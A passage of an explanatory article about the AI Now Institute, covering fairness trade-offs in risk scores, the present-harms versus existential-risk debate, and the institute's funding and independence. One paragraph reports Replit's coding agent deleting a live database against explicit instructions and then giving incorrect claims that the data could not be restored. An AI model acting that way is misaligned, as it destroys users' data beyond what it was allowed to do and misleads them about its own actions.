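With *c* and *v* both at 0.6, the last two factors multiply to 0.4 in both groups. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which gives 40% and 10%. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. Jon Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who both worked on the bail study, had proved a similar result with Manish Raghavan the year before. A score cannot equalize all of these measures at once unless it is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

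An engineer can still close the gap in false alarm rates, but both ways of doing so have a drawback. One is to flag many more people in group B until its false alarm rate also reaches 40%, which means 320 false alarms. Even if all 200 reoffenders in group B were flagged, only 38% of the flags there would be right, compared with 60% in group A. The other is to flag fewer people in group A, which means missing more of its reoffenders.

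Which trade-off to accept depends on what happens to the people the algorithm flags. False alarms matter most if flagged people go to jail, but if they get help finding a job, missing someone may be worse. Computer scientists have no special authority on that choice, which is good evidence for recommendation 6, in which Campolo and colleagues warned against looking for a one-time "fix" for fairness. According to Vecchione, participants at the July workshop had already asked for more discussion of "different definitions of bias". Unfortunately, the institute's press release then said ProPublica had "demonstrated" that the algorithm was biased, although it was biased by one reasonable definition and not by another. The release didn't mention Northpointe's reply or the theorem.

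The formula also treats the 500 and the 200 as given, but courts know only who was arrested again, not who reoffended. If officers patrol group A's neighborhoods more heavily, some of the difference between the groups comes from policing. Working out how much requires someone who knows how the police work, because adjusting the score won't show it.

Technical researchers can fairly reply that they can act on a bias once somebody has identified it. In a panel discussion printed in AI Matters, a newsletter for AI researchers, John Langford of Microsoft Research described a method for turning a broad class of learning algorithms into ones that satisfy a fairness constraint. Langford said a known bias could then be dealt with systematically. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork immediately asked for Langford's definition of fairness. That was the right question, but it doesn't refute Langford,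 because somebody still has to make the software meet a definition once a court or legislature has chosen one.

A 2019 study shows how well this can work. Ziad Obermeyer, Mullainathan and two colleagues examined software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Choosing a better target for the prediction removed most of the bias. This was an excellent technical repair, but the researchers could find it only because they understood how unequal American healthcare is.

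Repairs like this usually require data on race or health, which privacy law protects. EU lawmakers considered relaxing these protections in 2026 but decided against it. According to Cooley, developers may process such data to detect and correct bias only where strictly necessary.

Sometimes it is better to change the institution than the risk score. New York's judges wanted to know who would miss court, but Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah studied why people missed it and found that many forgot or misread the summons form. In New York City cases involving minor offenses, a clearer summons reduced missed appearances by 13% and text message reminders reduced them by 21%, without any need to predict who would miss court. Recommendation 6 was meant to encourage this kind of remedy, which a team working only on the fairness of a risk score would be unlikely to think of.

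If researchers follow what happens to people after the software changes, they can learn whether a particular repair helps and whether a text message would have helped more. More data will not settle which error rate to equalize.

### Present harms or distant risks?

In the October press release, Whittaker complained of "a tendency to focus on the distant future" when people discussed the risks of AI. Whittaker named no one, but there had been two prominent examples in 2017.

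In January the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. One called for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and another warned against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. On 15 July, five days after AI Now's symposium, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI threatened the existence of human civilization. He wanted a government agency to study the technology first and then regulate it. He said it would be too late if governments waited for a disaster, as they had with cars and aircraft.

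If a mistake could be impossible to undo, and the means of preventing it take years to develop, it makes sense to start early, even for someone who thinks disaster is unlikely or distant. Whittaker's side could answer that mistakes researchers could document were already harming defendants and teachers, and that the time legislators spent on superintelligence left less time for helping them. The two sides disagreed about how soon powerful AI would arrive and whether concern for one kind of risk crowds out concern for the other.

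The two groups had more in common than the complaint suggests. Only five of the Asilomar principles were listed as longer-term issues. Another principle called for any AI system involved in a judicial decision to give an explanation that a competent human authority could audit, which comes close to recommendation 1. Both groups worried about autonomous weapons, to which Campolo and colleagues gave "a special urgency". A co-founder of DeepMind, a company that set out to build general AI, joined AI Now's advisory board. Musk wanted to act early for much the same reason Ben Wizner had given at the Media Lab that week, which was that by the time the public understands a technology, it may be too entrenched to control.

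Whittaker was right about the evidence available in 2017. Houston's teachers had lost jobs over scores they could not check, while the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe rested on reasoning about systems that did not exist. But the "distant" future was closer than the word implied. Nine years later, AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some have done harm that their developers did not intend.

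In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives. It then produced incorrect messages that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

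This shows that the behavior of the models themselves is already a risk, though nothing here comes close to the end of civilization or proves Musk right about that. Replit's setup also made the deletion possible, because it let the agent reach live data. AI Now had always wanted people to study software together with the institution that uses it. An audit would have had to examine both the model and the company's procedures to find the agent's failure to follow instructions and the lack of a barrier around the live data.

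The AI Now Institute has stayed close to Whittaker's position. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, treated the promise of artificial general intelligence as a myth that helps companies avoid questions about their power. The institute also works on safety, particularly in military systems. In 2024 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, wrote with Sarah Myers West and Whittaker that debate about whether AI might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon had distracted people from the AI that armies already use for surveillance and targeting. That is a serious point about armies, but a weaker reason to put off work on what advanced models might do. Replit's agent did its damage in an ordinary software project, after its user had told it not to change anything.

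Whether one concern crowds out the other is partly a question of fact, which researchers could investigate by looking at budgets and legislation. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, while its rules for AI in hiring, schools and policing will not start until December 2027. This is roughly what Whittaker feared, but lawmakers wrote both sets of rules into the same act, and the delay to the second has much to do with the missing standards. There is no good evidence that work on advanced models caused the delay.

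Both sides have long agreed on testing before release. AI Now called for it in Recommendation 2 in 2017, and the Asilomar principles said that AI systems should be verifiably safe throughout their working lives. The two sides would test for different things, though. A laboratory test can detect dangerous abilities, but it could not have predicted what Chicago's police would do with a list of likely victims, so AI Now also wanted monitoring after release.

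They may also differ on how much the public should see. In August 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new US government process for advanced models. Many details of the process remain confidential. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, such as attack instructions that a model produced in testing. But a confidential process gives outsiders little chance to find flaws in the tests, and AI Now wanted companies to publish their methods so that outsiders could find such flaws.

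## The launch at NYU, the money and the question of independence

New York University celebrated the launch of the AI Now Institute on 15 November 2017. Crawford and Whittaker had just joined the Department of Technology, Culture and Society at its engineering school as faculty members, and Provost Katherine Fleming welcomed them. Crawford kept her job at Microsoft, and Whittaker kept hers at Google.

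The university offered the institute a base and access to other departments. NYU Tandon lists six partners: the schools of engineering, business, law and education, the Center for Data Science and the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. Gershgorn (2017) counted eight in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger than code*, an article for the news site Quartz. Whittaker also said six at the time, so six is probably right.

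The founders told Quartz they would begin by hiring "somewhat fewer than 100 researchers". Thirteen months later, *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) listed ten authors and two research assistants.

NYU Tandon names four members of the advisory board: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a California Supreme Court justice who spoke at the launch; Sherrilyn Ifill, who ran the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organization; Nicole Wong, who had spoken at the July symposium; and Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist who had helped found the mathematical study of fairness in algorithms. Quartz adds Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Three of the five were lawyers, which suited an institute concerned with due process. None came from a union, although labor was one of the institute's four research areas.

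### Was it the first of its kind?

NYU Tandon called the institute "the first of its kind". Gershgorn went further and wrote that there was "almost no academic or corporate research to be found" on how AI affects society. The 2017 Report, published a month earlier, refutes this, since much of it reviews such research. In October, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) had called the subject "a thriving field of study" and cited Crawford's own work as an example.

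At least two other institutes were already doing similar work: Data & Society, also in New York, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which had opened in 2016. In May 2017 Data & Society (2017) announced that it was joining the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded to study good practice in AI. Luminate's *Why we invested* describes a two-year grant of $850,000 to Data & Society from Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, for work on the fairness and accountability of automated decisions.

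By December 2018 Whittaker and colleagues were making a narrower claim, that AI Now was the first university research center "focused specifically on AI's social significance". This is defensible because Data & Society belongs to no university, though only the word "specifically" excludes the Leverhulme Centre, whose Cambridge researchers also study the nature of intelligence and the long-term future of AI. The institute also stopped calling itself the first AI institute founded and led by women and instead called itself "one of the few women-led AI institutes in the world".

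### Who paid

The MacArthur Foundation, a large philanthropy in Chicago, supported AI Now from the beginning. Its list of grants to the university, *New York University*, includes small sums for the first two symposiums and then $1.5 million in general support, which pays for an organization's work as a whole. In October 2017 the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for one program associate to guide research on AI and civil rights.

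The third funder was the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, a $27 million philanthropic fund launched in January 2017, with the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as anchor institutions. The MIT Media Lab's announcement, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, lists AI Now among seven groups that would share $1.7 million. Data & Society and the Leverhulme Centre were in the same round. The announcement doesn't list each group's share, but Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), in *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report*, give totals for the fund's whole life.

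| Grantor | Sum | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | $25,000 | 4 months, 2016 | First symposium |
| MacArthur Foundation | $10,000 | 4 months, 2017 | Second symposium |
| MacArthur Foundation | $1,500,000 | 4 years 3 months, from 2017 | General support |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $662,000 in all | Between 2017 and 2022 | Second symposium; research on AI in critical infrastructure; a method for public agencies to assess their algorithms |
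| Ford Foundation | $250,000 | January 2018 to August 2020 | Civil rights post |
| MacArthur Foundation | $15,000 | 1 month, 2018 | Workshop on challenging algorithms in court |
| MacArthur Foundation | $40,000 | 5 months, 2019 | Two more such workshops, in the US and the EU |

These grants total about $2.5 million, almost two-thirds of it from MacArthur. MacArthur's general support averages roughly $353,000 a year, which would pay for a few researchers but far fewer than 100.

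AI Now received more from the fund than the announcement suggests. According to Etulain and colleagues, the other six groups together received about $1.2 million over the fund's life, so AI Now must have received about $500,000 of the original $1.7 million, or more if any of the others received later grants. The fund chose grantees like AI Now through the networks of its director and anchor institutions, without an open competition. One of those institutions, the Media Lab, had also hosted the July symposium.

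Another $1.5 million may have come from Luminate, a philanthropic organization that split off from Omidyar Network in 2018. Omidyar Network said publicly that it had invested in AI Now, but the figure comes from the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory. The directory lists it twice, both times dated 1 January 2017, more than ten months before the institute opened. Without confirmation from Luminate, it isn't clear whether there was one grant of $1.5 million, two, or a grant of some other size.

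Companies gave money too. Google Open Research and Microsoft Research had supported the first symposium, although AI Now Institute's *2017 Symposium* names no company among the supporters of the second. In December 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame's essay in The Intercept, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, reported that Microsoft, Google and DeepMind had partly funded the institute. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, largely supports this, saying that in June 2024 AI Now's own website listed Microsoft Research and DeepMind among its past funders.

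Neither source gives amounts or dates, so the companies may have paid for a few workshops or for a large part of the payroll. DeepMind's money probably came from the ethics unit it had opened six weeks before the launch. Legassick and Harding said the unit would "conduct and fund" research, and a news report from the same day, *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017), named AI Now as a planned partner.

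### Studying one's own employer

Both founders drew salaries from companies whose products their institute studied. Two of the five known board members had similar ties, since Suleyman was at DeepMind and Dwork held a position at Microsoft as well as her chair at Harvard.

Whittaker defended this closeness as a source of knowledge. She said that the people who built AI systems and the people who studied their effects had no common language, and that part of the institute's work was "talking to the people who build the systems" about their assumptions and what they would want to know to act responsibly. Outsiders find this difficult. Etulain and colleagues report that the fund's grantees had much more trouble engaging with companies than with public officials, and that companies were less willing to say whether the research had been useful to them.

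But AI Now's work from 2017 shows little sign of inside knowledge. The founders' account of Chicago's heat list drew on a published RAND study, and the 2017 Report's evidence on Uber came from academics and a newspaper. The founders could have used all of these sources without working for Google or Microsoft.

Ochigame argued against such ties in an essay, after 14 months as a graduate researcher in Joi Ito's AI ethics group at the Media Lab. Ochigame left in August 2019, when Ito apologized for taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to the essay, technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid laws that would restrict their products. A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict or even ban its use. Companies can accept either of the first two, so they have a reason to pay for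 research that treats the problem as one of ethics or biased data. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and three other cities passed bans on face recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

Ochigame's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, whose staff drafted a statement in late 2018 on a California bill that would expand the use of risk scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such scores altogether and objected that the draft presented them as a technical problem that better data could solve. Ito privately agreed that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab remained a member. The final statement did add that many experts believed no one should be detained on a score alone without a hearing.

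This is persuasive about the Partnership, where companies had a direct part in the work. It offers much less evidence about AI Now, which the essay mentions in one sentence, in a list of institutes with industry money. Ochigame gives no example of a company changing or blocking anything AI Now wrote. Still, several of the main people in the essay had been close to AI Now. Ito had opened its symposium, and Suleyman and Dwork were on its board. Dwork told Ochigame that Microsoft managers had encouraged the early research on fairness because the company was building a new advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems".

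Ochigame's three kinds of regulation are a reasonable test of AI Now's publications, and the 2017 Report's results are mixed. Its first recommendation, on black box systems, was a real restriction. The other nine were mostly for companies and researchers to improve their own practices, and a company could have welcomed nearly all of them.

The 2018 report would have been harder to welcome. Whittaker and colleagues began their recommendations with government regulation and wanted communities to have the right to reject face recognition. They asked companies that sell AI to governments to waive trade secrecy and other legal claims that prevent a full audit. They also described Google's work on a military drone program and Microsoft employees' protests against their company's contract with ICE. Crawford still worked at Microsoft and Whittaker at Google, and the report lists those affiliations.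 Whittaker and colleagues argued that codes of ethics have little effect unless someone enforces them, a year before Ochigame said much the same.

Company ties did not keep AI Now from criticizing its founders' employers. They may still have affected which subjects it took up, but that is harder to detect because there are no reports to read on the subjects it left out. AI Now does not seem to have published a reply to the essay. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), a scholarly collection on AI ethics and capital, later reprinted it.

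### Leaving Google and NYU

By the time the essay appeared, Whittaker had left Google. In 2018 she wrote a petition against the drone program, Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed it, and Google did not renew the contract. That November she helped organize a walkout of over 20,000 employees, prompted by a reported $90 million payout to an executive accused of sexual misconduct. In April 2019 Whittaker told colleagues that Google had changed her role and that, to stay, she would have to give up her work on AI ethics and at AI Now. Google denied retaliating against her. She resigned in July.

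If Whittaker's account is right, Google tried to separate her from AI Now, which she co-led with one other person and which studied Google's products, and failed because she was willing to lose her job. AI Now could not count on every employee to make that choice. Her position at Google had also been valuable, though more for organizing than for research. A month after the walkout, AI Now's 2018 report recommended legal and workplace protections for employees who organize, refuse work on ethical grounds or expose wrongdoing.

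Crawford, by contrast, was still working at Microsoft Research and no longer active at AI Now as of June 2024, according to InfluenceWatch.

The institute separated from NYU in mid-2022. At first it operated under a fiscal sponsor, Aspiration, an established nonprofit that received and managed its money because the institute had no charitable status of its own. By November 2025 the Ford Foundation was making grants directly to AI Now Institute Inc., which is now a tax-exempt nonprofit.

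Today the AI Now Institute takes no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it studies. It also says it has allowed no funder, "past or present", to dictate its research or findings. Outsiders can check the rule on donations fairly easily, but they have to take the institute's word that funders have not dictated its work.

The rule does not make AI Now independent of its remaining funders. The institute says that "in general" its money is not earmarked for specific projects, but some large recent grants are for work on particular subjects. In February 2026, the MacArthur Foundation announced $2 million to expand AI Now's work on national security, in *10 million to advance AI by and for people*. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes another $500,000, from a pooled fund, for work on AI's effects on labor, climate and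 government.

For the year to October 2026, the Ford Foundation gave AI Now $367,500 in general support for its research on the harms of "unaccountable and concentrated power" in the technology industry. A researcher there who concluded that concentrated power did little harm might reasonably worry that the grant would not be renewed. Ochigame's argument that funders influence which questions researchers ask also applies to foundations, though they do not usually sell the product under study.

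A ban on corporate donors still allows money from private fortunes made in technology and finance. Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment, the foundation of the hedge fund manager David Siegel, both helped to found the pooled fund. In Ochigame's essay, Siegel proposes that internet companies regulate themselves through a body like the one that oversees Wall Street brokers.

Conservative critics have worried more about Omidyar's money than about Microsoft's. In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission appointed Whittaker and two AI Now colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, as advisers on AI. InfluenceWatch cites a report in the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, that groups funded by Omidyar, including AI Now, had used their influence to place people in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. The appointments show that the commission's leadership liked AI Now's ideas,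 and that explains them more simply than a plan by a donor would.

Kak and Myers West now run the institute as co-executive directors. Whittaker, who became president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal in 2022, is chief advisor. The institute's website lists 21 people, including fellows and part-time advisers. In 2017 MacArthur described a research effort that worked in partnership with industry, universities and affected communities. Today AI Now describes itself as a policy research institute that looks for openings to change policy and tries to "advance narratives" with its allies. That makes it more independent of the companies but also more of an advocate, so its reports need the same scrutiny as any other campaigner's evidence.

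Its recent work includes a guest report on the corporate structure of AI companies and a statement to Congress on an economic bill, both from November 2026. Aashna Agarwal, a member of its staff, testified before the New York City Council in October.
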